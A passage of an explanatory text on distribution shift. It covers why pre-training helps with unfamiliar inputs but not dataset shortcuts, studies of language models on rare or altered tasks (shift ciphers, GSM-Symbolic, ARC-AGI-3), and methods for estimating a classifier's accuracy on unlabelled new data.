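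Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pre-training helps with one cause of failure, poor extrapolation, but not with another, dataset bias. Poor extrapolation occurs when a model fails because the new data contain something absent from the fine-tuning data, as when a model fine-tuned on daytime photographs has to work at night. Dataset bias occurs when the fine-tuning data contain a shortcut. For instance, if most of the cats were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors, a model may use the background to tell them apart and fail on outdoor cats, even though it has seen a few.

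They prove a version of this for logistic regression. Suppose there are equally many cats and dogs, and the model uses two clues, the setting and the animal's shape, each with value +1 or −1. The setting indicates the right animal in 90% of the fine-tuning photographs, and the shape does so in 80%, independently of the setting. Whatever weights the model starts with, training brings them to ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the setting and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the shape. Because the setting has the larger weight, the model always gives the answer the setting indicates. Its accuracy is therefore 90% on photographs like the fine-tuning ones, but falls to 10% if the setting is right in only 10% of new photographs. Pre-training can't prevent this, because it changes only the starting weights.

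Now add a third feature, darkness, which is zero in every daytime photograph, so training never changes its weight. At night, the model's answers depend partly on the weight it started with, and good pre-training can supply a better one than a random start. In general, the final weights are

ŵ = w\* + (the part of the starting weights perpendicular to every fine-tuning input),

where w\* depends only on the fine-tuning data. Pre-training can affect only the second term, which makes no difference on inputs that are combinations of those in the fine-tuning data.

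By the same reasoning, pre-training might help with a shortcut that has no exceptions in the fine-tuning data. If every cat in that data were indoors, an outdoor cat would be something new. In the earlier example, too, the two features always agreed, and the starting weights determined which one the classifier relied on. So, at least in this simple model, a shortcut with some exceptions can be harder for pre-training to fix than one with none.

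The theorem doesn't hold exactly for neural networks, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on four altered versions of ImageNet. The first two contained no new kinds of image. In one, a colour tint that had predicted the category during fine-tuning no longer did, and in the other, the category frequencies changed. The last two did contain new kinds of image, with random tints in one and upside-down photographs in the other. Fine-tuned CLIP models, and models with a different kind of pre-training, had almost no effective robustness to the first two shifts but substantial effective robustness to the last two.

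They also split the sketches and renditions into images that looked as if they could have come from ImageNet and images that didn't. Pre-training helped much more on the second group, as predicted. On ImageNet-V2, pre-training helped little with either group, possibly because those photographs are harder rather than unfamiliar.

Results from language models fit the same distinction. BERT could handle new kinds of text but still learned a shortcut from its fine-tuning data. When Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI's sentence pairs from telephone conversations, its accuracy was 81.4% on that kind of text and barely changed on letters (82.3%) or face-to-face conversations (80.8%). But in the experiment with 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, none did much better than guessing on pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer.

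If the two problems are separate, treating both should help. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on satellite images, where models have to handle images from later years and from regions with little training data. They combined CLIP pre-training with a method that retrains a network's last layer on data balanced between groups. Each method gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave the most. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images.

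Pre-training also makes it easier to replace biased fine-tuning data, because the new dataset can be small. In CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so models learn to use gender as a clue to hair colour. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole dataset gave little effective robustness for the worst-performing group. Cohen-Wang and colleagues made a set of 64 images by pairing photographs of women with copies in which the hair colour was changed. Fine-tuning the same model on this set gave high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though it contained no men. Networks without pre-training needed many more images to become comparably accurate. The researchers could design these images because they already knew which shortcut to remove.

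Zero-shot classification avoids the biases of a fine-tuning dataset, but not those of the model's web pre-training data. OpenAI's researchers caution that a zero-shot model can still use a shortcut that holds in both its pre-training data and the test data. A high score on such a test doesn't show whether the shortcut will fail on other data.

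## Language models on rare, altered and unfamiliar problems

Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 write text in response to almost any request. As with CLIP, outsiders can't check which test problems are new to these models, because the models learn from text from across the internet and the developers of many leading models don't disclose what that text includes.

By the strict definition, almost every request to a language model is out of distribution, because it didn't come from the process that produced the training text. The label covers both questions that thousands of websites answer and puzzles nobody has posed before, so it doesn't help predict which ones the model will get wrong. A language model also has no single training distribution, because developers first train it to predict the next word of internet text, then to follow instructions, and may then train it on reasoning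 problems. And because people post test questions online, a model may have trained on the questions researchers use to test it.

Researchers therefore use problems that are probably unlike the training text, such as tasks that are rare on the internet, altered versions of familiar tasks, and new tasks of their own. Some also train models from scratch so that they know exactly what the training data contained.

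### Predicting failures from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used rare tasks to test the idea that training a system to predict the next word (autoregression) affects everything else it does. They made three predictions. A model should do worse on rare tasks than on common ones that are no harder. It should also do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if a fixed rule determines that answer. Unlikely inputs should lower accuracy too, but by less.

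The first prediction follows from the number of examples in training. For the second, they used Bayes' rule, by which

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". When a fixed rule determines the answer, only one output fits the input, so P(output) shouldn't matter. But a model that has learned the rule imperfectly gives some probability to several outputs, and P(output) then helps to decide between them. Suppose a coded message reads "Well, if they don't code, so be it". The model might treat the coded text as nine times as likely to have come from "code" as from "come". If "come" is 30 times as likely as "code" in that sentence, the odds favour "come" by 30 to 9, and the model gives the wrong answer.

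GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made this kind of mistake. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences, changed one word in each, encoded them, and asked the models to decode them. Both models produced the likelier word more often than the correct one. For instance, GPT-4 produced "a bridge of their own" instead of "a bridge of their owl".

The code in these tests was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The method is the same for all 25 possible shifts, but people use some shifts more than others. Forum users hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for an example. These were the three most common shifts in C4, a public collection of web text that the researchers used as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data.

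The researchers told each model how many places to shift the letters, showed it an example, and gave it 100 ordinary sentences to decode. GPT-4 decoded 82% correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% correctly with every other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2. A person who can shift letters by one place and by three can also shift them by two, so GPT-4 evidently hadn't learned the general method.

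The probability of the answer also affected accuracy. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?". It decoded only 13% of scrambled ones like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?".

Both models spelled more than 99% of 1,000 test words correctly, so they had the information about letters that the ciphers required. Without it, any cipher could have been unfairly hard, because language models process text in chunks rather than letters.

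The same pattern appeared in other tasks. GPT-4 was right 33% of the time when multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but never when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. It sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in C4. It did about equally well at sorting numbers into ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), which are mentioned about equally often in C4, so the difficulty is not sorting in reverse.

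C4, the stand-in for GPT-4's training data, didn't predict every result. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mixture of documents. A forecaster who can't see the training data can therefore rank tasks in the wrong order of difficulty even if the theory is sound.

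GPT-4's own difficulty ratings did not help predict its errors. The researchers took 15 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly and asked it to rate the difficulty of each from 1 to 10. It gave every question a 1, the easiest rating.

### How the forecast has aged

These predictions appeared in the same paper as the results, so outsiders can't check which came first. The researchers had also chosen tasks on which they expected errors. OpenAI's o1 allowed a fairer test, because the predictions had been public for a year when a preview of the model came out in September 2024. OpenAI had trained o1 to write a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

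McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1, a model optimized for reasoning, was still less accurate when the correct answer was less probable. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote longer chains of thought when the answer was unlikely.

The prediction about rare tasks was less accurate. GPT-4 scored only 3% when forming a word from the second letters of other words and 76% when using the first letters, while o1 scored 99.9% and 100%. o1's scores on the common and rare versions of the other tasks were also close. The gap reappeared only when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having o1 sort lists of words that all began with "i". On two of the five tasks, o1 also used many more steps for the rare version, despite almost equal accuracy.

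So the forecast was still mostly right about which problems are harder, but a developer who had used GPT-4's 3% to decide what o1 could do would have been badly wrong. McCoy and colleagues had warned against that use in 2023, writing that they were predicting relative difficulty and not what language models can't do. They also suggest getting round the problem by letting the model run code. A program that shifts letters works equally well whether or not the result is a likely sentence.

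### Altered school mathematics

GSM8K is a public set of more than 8,000 school mathematics questions that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) suspected that models did well on it partly because they had trained on its test questions. They turned 100 of those questions into templates whose names and numbers could change while the steps of the solution stayed the same. They then generated 50 versions of each template, making 50 tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them.

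They also added clauses to questions. Some affect the answer, such as a discount on bills above $10, and others are irrelevant. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so he has 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

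| Model (accuracy, %) | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

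The table leaves out some models whose published scores look like copying errors. For example, the two versions of Llama3-8B scored 55.8% and 76.0% on the full GSM8K test, but their scores with new names and numbers are identical, and so are the margins of error.

The irrelevant clauses reduced accuracy the most. School questions rarely include a number that the solver doesn't need, so "use every number" is a shortcut that almost always works on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues propose much the same explanation. They also showed the models eight solved examples before each question. These were either versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause or other questions with irrelevant clauses that the solutions ignored. The examples recovered little of the lost accuracy, except in some of the weaker models.

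Some of these questions are arguably unclear. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, and a careful reader might wonder why the question mentions the donation. The paper doesn't report how people do on the same questions, so it can't show how much of the drop is specific to language models.

The drop in accuracy from adding relevant clauses is harder to attribute to distribution shift, because those clauses make the questions take more work to solve. As with the dense wheat fields, accuracy might have fallen even if the models had trained on many similar questions.

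### Whether new names and numbers lower accuracy

The drops that would suggest memorisation, those from new names and numbers, are also the least certain. Phi-3-mini lost 4.3 points, but its original score of 85% came from only 100 questions and has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested for significance as if the original score were exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that the original questions are also a sample, and that the differences are not significant under a test that allows for this.

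In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question will answer it correctly whatever names it contains, so a model's answers shouldn't vary at all. They show that Gemma2-9b sometimes gets the renamed version of a question wrong after answering the original correctly. This is good evidence that the model is inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the model does worse on new questions on average, because it may also get some originals wrong and their renamed versions right.

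Most of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than on the new versions. That would be unlikely if each model were equally likely to do better on either set, but all of them answered the same 100 questions, and the originals may have been slightly easier. For example, the new versions have somewhat larger numbers. Gemma2-9b-it did 98.9% of its calculations correctly on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. In a solution with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points if any error makes the final answer wrong. The model's accuracy actually fell by about eight points, so arithmetic errors explain at most part of the drop.

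These objections don't apply to the results for irrelevant clauses, where even the best model lost almost 19 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of the time weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning. There is some reason for caution about that conclusion in their table, where the newest and strongest models lost much less than the others, and o1-preview lost almost nothing when the researchers added relevant clauses.

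All the paper's results are for models from 2024 or earlier, but people still cite it widely, as *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post about 2026 models, complains. Models have since become far better at mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem. A model that can do this probably wouldn't lose 30 points because of irrelevant details such as the size of some kiwis. But solving a hard problem doesn't show how often irrelevant details mislead the model, so we can't assume that the 2024 percentages do or don't apply to newer models.

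### Models whose training data are fully known

Nobody outside the companies that train models like these can say how far an altered question is from the training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training language models from scratch on strings of letters.

The problems use two operations, R and M. R replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. M moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write both the intermediate string and the final one. The table shows how often it got both right.

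| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| R then R | R then R | 100% |
| R then R, R then M, M then R | M then M | 0.01% |
| R then R | R then M | 0% |
| R then R | M then M | 0% |

The last two results are unsurprising, because training only on R gives a model no information about what M does, and it would give a person none either.

The 0.01% result is more interesting because the model had trained on both operations and only their combination was new. It wrote the intermediate string correctly every time but almost always got the final one wrong. In the training data, every M in first place had an R after it, so the model probably learned the shortcut of following M with R whatever the problem asked for.

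Zhao and colleagues also found the opposite error. When they trained a model only on R then M and tested it on M then R, the final string was always right and the intermediate one always wrong, so checking only the final strings would have missed the error. Both orders give the same result (APPLE becomes CCYRN), so the model could reach the right answer by the steps it had learned instead of the ones the problem required.

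Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning depends on how close a problem is to the training data, and support this with a theorem. But like the older theory about new test sets, the theorem only sets an upper limit on how much the error can rise for a given distance between the training and test distributions. When the training data never include M then M and the test contains nothing else, the distance is as large as possible, and any error rate is consistent with the theorem. A model that had learned the two operations properly would have scored 100% at the same distance.

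Results from small models trained on two operations may not apply to large models trained on internet text. Zhao and colleagues reply that their results were consistent across hundreds of models with between 62,000 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But the difference in training data matters too. Little in three combinations would lead a model to treat the two operations as separate steps that can go in any order, while internet text contains a vast number of procedures combined in many ways. Similarly, in the image experiments, training on one kind of noise didn't help with another, but training on a wide variety of changes did.

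The results from the study's two largest models, Llama3-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, are inconclusive because both had already been trained on other data, so the researchers no longer knew exactly what was new to them. o1's results point the other way. It handled rare ciphers about as well as common ones when the message was an ordinary sentence, and a shift cipher is the same kind of operation as R.

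The experiment shows that a model can write fluent, partly correct steps without having learned the procedure they seem to follow. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on data that included around 0.015% examples of the missing kind, it generally learned to handle them quickly. Such a failure may therefore disappear once a developer adds a few relevant examples, and people outside the company may never learn why.

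### New games with no instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games designed so that nobody could have trained on them. Each game appears on a 64 × 64 grid without instructions, and the player has to find out what the moves do and what the goal is. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways. The foundation released 25 games and kept 110 more for its own tests and for competitions. According to its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve every game, while all frontier AI systems scored below 1% in March. After the foundation rescored the results in April, the best score was 0.50%.

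The scoring penalises wasted moves as well as unfinished levels, so a score of 0.50% doesn't mean that the system solved one game in 200. According to *Schema* (2026), if a person playing for the first time takes h actions to finish a level and the system takes a, the system earns (h/a)² for that level, up to a limit of 1.15. Later levels count for more, and a cap prevents extra credit for speed from making up for unfinished levels. A system that finished every level of every game would score 1% if it took ten times as many actions as a person, and 63% if it took 1.26 times as many.

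Scores rose quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7%, and 99.9% in a different set-up.

The two set-ups use different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game and determines how much of its earlier work it can use. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse what it has worked out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none". That is 34 points higher than its score in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000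 compared with $26,000.

The fair comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, is 62.7% to 7.8%, because both scores came from the Standard harness. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. OpenAI had reported in July that keeping Sol's reasoning and compressing its history tripled its scores. With OpenAI's harness, Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had got past the first level under the official conditions. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16%, but the company is describing its own product.

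Part of what looked like an inability to handle unfamiliar games was therefore a loss of memory between moves. The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike, but the harness that people will use with a system is the relevant one for predicting whether it will fail in practice.

ARC Prize describes a real change in how Astra plays, and the harness doesn't explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%. Astra wrote down each game's rules as short logical statements in its own shorthand, and it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this a "meaningful step change" in a comment that OpenAI published in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

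The games may no longer have been unfamiliar by September. The foundation had kept most of them secret, but anyone could study the 25 public ones, and developers could build similar games and train on them. As with CLIP and drawings, some of the improvement may have come from a smaller shift from the training data instead of a better ability to handle shifts, and the two can't be separated using the scores.

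Selection also partly explains the low scores in March. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report from before the release, describes the aim as games that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". Like ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a particular network got wrong, such a benchmark starts with low scores by design. Those scores show that a weakness exists, but not how common it is among new tasks or how long it will last.

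Someone who took the March scores as a sign of what AI systems couldn't do would have been wrong within six months. Drawing a straight line through the best scores in March and July would have given a better forecast, but still not a good one, of about 40% in early September. A forecaster would have needed to know why the systems were failing. A developer can fix poor memory between moves in weeks, and OpenAI largely fixed it by changing two settings. The effect of unlikely answers comes from next-word prediction, and it persisted in o1 after a change in training removed most of the other failures McCoy and colleagues had found.

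## Estimating accuracy in a new setting from unlabelled data

Finding out why a system fails takes time and often requires access to its training data, and a developer may need an estimate of the system's accuracy sooner. For example, a hospital considering an X-ray classifier might have the classifier, some labelled X-rays from the place that developed it, and thousands of its own X-rays without diagnoses. Performance-prediction methods use these to estimate how accurate the classifier would be on the hospital's patients.

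### Average confidence

Most classifiers give each class a probability and choose the class with the highest probability, which is called the classifier's confidence. A calibrated classifier is right on 70% of the examples where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other confidence level. Its average confidence therefore equals its accuracy, and calculating that average requires no labels.

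Neural networks are often overconfident. Developers can correct this on ID data with temperature scaling, which divides the network's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This changes the network's confidence but not its answers. But a network calibrated on ID data seldom stays calibrated on new data, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) note in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*.

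Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed using the change in confidence instead of its level. Their method, difference of confidences, estimates the new accuracy as

ID accuracy − (average ID confidence − average new confidence).

If the network is overconfident by the same amount in both settings, the overconfidence cancels out.

Suppose a developer has ten labelled ID examples and ten unlabelled new ones, and the network's confidence on each is as follows.

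| Examples | Confidence (%) |
|---|---|
| ID, answered correctly | 99, 98, 97, 96, 94, 92, 89, 65 |
| ID, answered wrongly | 85, 55 |
| New, correct answers unknown | 98, 96, 93, 91, 88, 86, 64, 60, 54, 50 |

The network's ID accuracy is 80% and its average ID confidence is 87%, so it is overconfident by 7 points. Its average confidence on the new examples is 78%. The average confidence method therefore estimates the new accuracy at 78%, and difference of confidences estimates it at 80 − (87 − 78) = 71%.

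Accuracy may fall faster than confidence, so Guillory and colleagues also tested a version that learns the relation between the two from other, labelled shifts. If accuracy fell by 1.5 points for every point of confidence on those shifts, the 9-point fall in the example would imply a 13.5-point fall in accuracy, to 66.5%. This version's estimates were more accurate on average than those from plain average confidence, but it depends on the relation being similar in the new setting. Guillory and colleagues learned the relation from artificially corrupted images, and the advantage shrank or disappeared for networks trained on similar corruptions, probably because the corrupted images no longer differed much from those networks' training data.

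### Why distance is a poor guide

Another approach is to measure how far the new data are from the ID data and predict a larger drop in accuracy for a larger distance. Guillory and colleagues tried several such distances, all calculated from a network's internal features. One was the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of the features in the two sets. For another, they trained a second classifier to tell ID images from new ones and used its success as the distance. They then fitted a regression for each distance on one group of synthetic corruptions to predict the drop in accuracy.

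The regressions worked well on other kinds of corruption, where estimates from the Fréchet distance were off by 3.9 points on average, as good as those from difference of confidences. On natural shifts, such as sketches and re-collected photographs, none of the distances did better than plain average confidence, and most did worse. Assuming that accuracy would not change gave an average error of 23 points, and the distances based on telling the two sets apart hardly improved on that. Difference of confidences, with its regression fitted to the same corruptions, was off by 5.0 points.

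Guillory and colleagues give two possible explanations: the distances may mainly capture information that matters for synthetic shifts, or a regression fitted to synthetic shifts may not carry over to natural ones. In either case, a single number for distance leaves out the direction of the change. A classifier can stay accurate when new images differ greatly from the ID images in features it ignores, yet fail badly when they differ slightly in the one feature it relies on. Confidence has the advantage of depending on the classifier's own decision.

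### Counting confident answers

Garg and colleagues proposed a method called average thresholded confidence, which counts confident answers instead of averaging confidence. The developer first chooses a threshold t so that

share of ID examples with confidence below t = ID error rate.

The estimated accuracy in the new setting is then the share of new examples with confidence above t.

In the table, two of the ten ID answers are wrong, so two ID examples must be below the threshold. Any value between 65% and 85% works, such as 75%. (With thousands of labelled examples, the range would be much narrower.) Six of the ten new examples are above 75%, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. The three methods give estimates of 78%, 71% and 60% for the same ten examples, and without labels nobody can tell which is closest to the true accuracy.

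The threshold doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. In the table, one wrong answer is above it, at 85%, and one right answer is below it, at 65%. The count is still correct on ID data because these two cancel out. Garg and colleagues expect the method to work when the new setting also has as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it.

They proved that this happens in a simple model where the only change is how often a shortcut points to the right class. To see why, suppose every image contains a real signal of the correct class, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 10. The classifier's score is this strength, plus 4 if the shortcut is right or minus 4 if it is wrong. A negative score means a wrong answer, and confidence depends on the score's absolute value.

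When the shortcut is right, the scores range from 4 to 14 and every answer is correct. When it is wrong, they range from −4 to 6, so 40% of the answers are wrong. If the shortcut is wrong on 10% of the ID images, the ID error rate is 4%. The developer must then set the threshold at a score of size 2 to put 4% of the ID images below it, because 40% of the images with a wrong shortcut score between −2 and 2, and none of the others do. If the shortcut is wrong on 70% of the new images, the error rate and the share below the threshold both rise to 28%. The accuracy estimate of 72% is therefore exactly right, even though the classifier relies on a shortcut that fails on most of the new images.

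The balance is lost if the real signal also weakens. Suppose its strength in the new setting is between 0 and 5. When the shortcut is wrong, the scores range from −4 to 1, so 80% of the answers are wrong, but only 60% of the scores are between −2 and 2. The estimated accuracy is then 58%, while the true accuracy is 44%. Garg and colleagues found the same kind of overestimate when they narrowed the range of the real signal in their model.

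Developers can also use a score other than confidence. Garg and colleagues usually got the best results with negative entropy, Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i. Confidence does not depend on how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes. For example, probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% give the same confidence as 60%, 20% and 20%, but the second set has a lower negative entropy because it is more spread out. With two classes, both scores rank examples in the same order, so the choice makes no difference.

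### Agreement between networks

The methods so far need only one network. With several, a developer can also use how often they give the same answer. Fitting the line that relates models' ID and OOD accuracies normally requires labelled data from the new setting, but in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek, Jiang and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows nearly the same line. Since measuring agreement doesn't require labels, a developer can estimate the line in four steps:

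1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled ID data.
2. For every pair of networks, measure the share of examples on which they agree, once on ID data and once on the new data.
3. Rescale these shares with Φ⁻¹ and fit a line to them.
4. If the points lie close to the line, use it to convert each network's ID accuracy into an estimate for the new setting.

Suppose networks A, B and C have ID accuracies of 92%, 88% and 84%, and agree as follows.

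| Pair | ID agreement | New agreement | ID, rescaled | New, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 77% | 1.282 | 0.739 |
| A and C | 85% | 71% | 1.036 | 0.553 |
| B and C | 80% | 64% | 0.842 | 0.358 |

The least-squares line through these points is

new = 0.860 × ID − 0.355.

Network A's ID accuracy of 92% rescales to 1.405. The line maps this to 0.853, and undoing the rescaling gives an estimated accuracy of 80.3%. The estimates for B and C are 74.4% and 69.1%.

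This method uses the new data only to find the line, so two networks with the same ID accuracy always get the same estimate. Baek and colleagues also developed a version that uses each network's agreement with the others on the new data. If a pair agrees more there than the line predicts, this version raises the pair's average estimate. Each pair gives one equation for the sum of its two unknown accuracies (after rescaling), so three networks give three equations, which are enough to solve for all three accuracies. In the example, the estimates become 80.8%, 73.2% and 69.7%.

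A developer with only one network can save copies of it at different points in training and compare their predictions. Baek and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 network and an ImageNet network. The copies' agreement gave lines close to the correct ones, though the accuracy estimates were slightly worse than those from independently trained networks.

This method's main advantage is that the developer can check part of its assumption without labels. On the tissue slides of Camelyon17, neither accuracy (r² = 0.26) nor agreement (r² = 0.23) followed a line, so a developer who plotted the agreement would have known not to rely on the estimates.

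The check can't catch every failure, because agreement can fit a line closely even when that line differs from the one for accuracy. This happened on CIFAR-10.2, one of the rebuilt test sets, where r² was above 0.99 for both lines. For a network with 90% ID accuracy, the agreement line predicts 80.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, while the accuracy line predicts 75.7%. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the two lines matched for neural networks but not for older kinds of model, such as random forests and nearest neighbours, even though the accuracies of all these models, including the neural networks, fell on the same line. Baek and colleagues have no explanation for this difference.

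Agreement is most misleading when all the networks make the same mistake, as the 100 copies of BERT did on passive sentences. Nearly all their answers were wrong, but they agreed about as often as on ID data, so an estimate based on agreement would have shown hardly any drop in accuracy.

### Why no method can work for every shift

All these methods can fail, and a better method could not avoid this. The diagnostic model described earlier flags 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones, and was developed on a sample in which half were sick. Suppose that it flags a scan exactly when the scan has a shadow, and that scans differ in no other way. At a new clinic, 240 of 1,000 scans have a shadow. The table shows two ways this could happen.

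| Number of patients | Sick, shadow | Sick, no shadow | Healthy, shadow | Healthy, no shadow | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1: label shift | 160 | 40 | 80 | 720 | 88.0% |
| World 2: covariate shift | 213 | 138 | 27 | 622 | 83.5% |

In world 1, the disease is less common than in the original sample, but it causes shadows just as often. In world 2, shadows are less common, but a patient with a shadow is just as likely to be sick as before. The 1,000 scans, the model and the original labelled data are the same in both worlds. Any method that uses only these must give the same estimate in both, so it is wrong in at least one. More scans from the clinic won't help, since they will look the same in both worlds too.

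The gap here is only 4.5 points because both worlds keep part of the original relation between shadows and disease. In the earlier example of swapped cats and dogs, the gap is 100 points.

Suppose a forecaster knows the ID distribution p(x, y) and the new distribution of inputs q(x) exactly, which is more than any real dataset can provide. Garg and colleagues proved that the forecaster can determine the new accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if this knowledge, together with some assumption about the shift, leaves just one possibility for q(y | x), the new relation between inputs and labels. A forecaster who knows q(y | x) can calculate any classifier's accuracy. To see why the condition is also necessary, suppose two versions of q(y | x) are possible, and consider a classifier that, on the inputs where they differ, always gives an answer that is more likely under the first version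 than under the second. Its accuracy is higher if the first version is true, and the forecaster cannot tell which version is true.

Estimating accuracy for every possible classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier for the new setting. A method might still work for particular classifiers, because two possible sets of labels for the same data can give one classifier the same accuracy, and networks trained in the usual way are a small and unusual subset of all possible classifiers. But such a method still relies on an assumption about how the data will shift, even if nobody has stated it.

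### An upper limit on the error

A developer who can't get an exact estimate might settle for a guarantee that the error won't exceed some level. The best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier h chosen from some family H, such as all linear classifiers, it has the form

new error of h ≤ ID error of h + d + λ.

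The first term on the right is the ordinary test error, which the developer can measure with labelled ID data.

The second term, d, measures the distance between the two sets of inputs. Any two classifiers from H disagree on some fraction of the ID data and some fraction of the new data, and d is the largest gap between these two fractions for any pair in H. It ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on labels, but finding the pair with the largest gap is usually impractical.

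The third term, λ, is the smallest total of ID error and new error that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is small if one classifier does well in both settings, and large if the correct labels have changed so much that no classifier in H can.

For the proof, let g be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on a new example, either g is also wrong or h and g disagree, so h's error on new data is at most g's error on new data plus the rate at which they disagree there. That rate is at most d higher than their rate of disagreement on ID data. They can disagree on an ID example only if one of them is wrong, so their ID disagreement rate is at most the sum of their ID errors. Combining these bounds, h's error on new data is at most its ID error plus d plus g's errors on ID and new data, which sum to λ.

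The developer can't calculate λ without labels from the new setting. In the cats and dogs example, the ID error and d are both zero, so λ accounts for the whole failure. The version of the theorem in Tian's lecture slides (2024), *Lecture 2*, has a separate term for how much the correct labels differ between the two settings, which also can't be calculated without those labels. People who use the bound for prediction have to assume that the unknown term is small.

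### How the bound does on real networks

Even with an estimate of λ, the bound may be too loose to use. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) tested it on about 12,000 networks and three collections of images, including rotated handwritten digits and PACS, the set of objects in different artistic styles. They had labels for the new images, so they could estimate all three terms.

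The bound was loose mainly because of d. In most cases λ was small, so one classifier could have done well on both the ID and the new images. But the networks' features made it easy to tell the two sets apart, which made d large. The same would happen if all the ID images were on the left half of a page and all the new ones on the right, with circles in the top half and squares in the bottom half on both sides. A horizontal line would classify every image correctly, but a vertical line would separate ID from new perfectly, so d would be at its maximum of 1 and the bound would only guarantee that the error is at most 100%.

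A loose bound could still be useful if it was higher for networks that did worse, so Vedantam and colleagues calculated its rank correlation with the true error. Leaving out λ lowered the correlation from 0.50 to 0.14 for one version of the bound and from 0.22 to 0.03 for another. The drop is unsurprising, since λ contains information from the new labels, which a developer wouldn't have. A network's ID error alone had a correlation of 0.71, so adding the distance to it made the ranking much worse.

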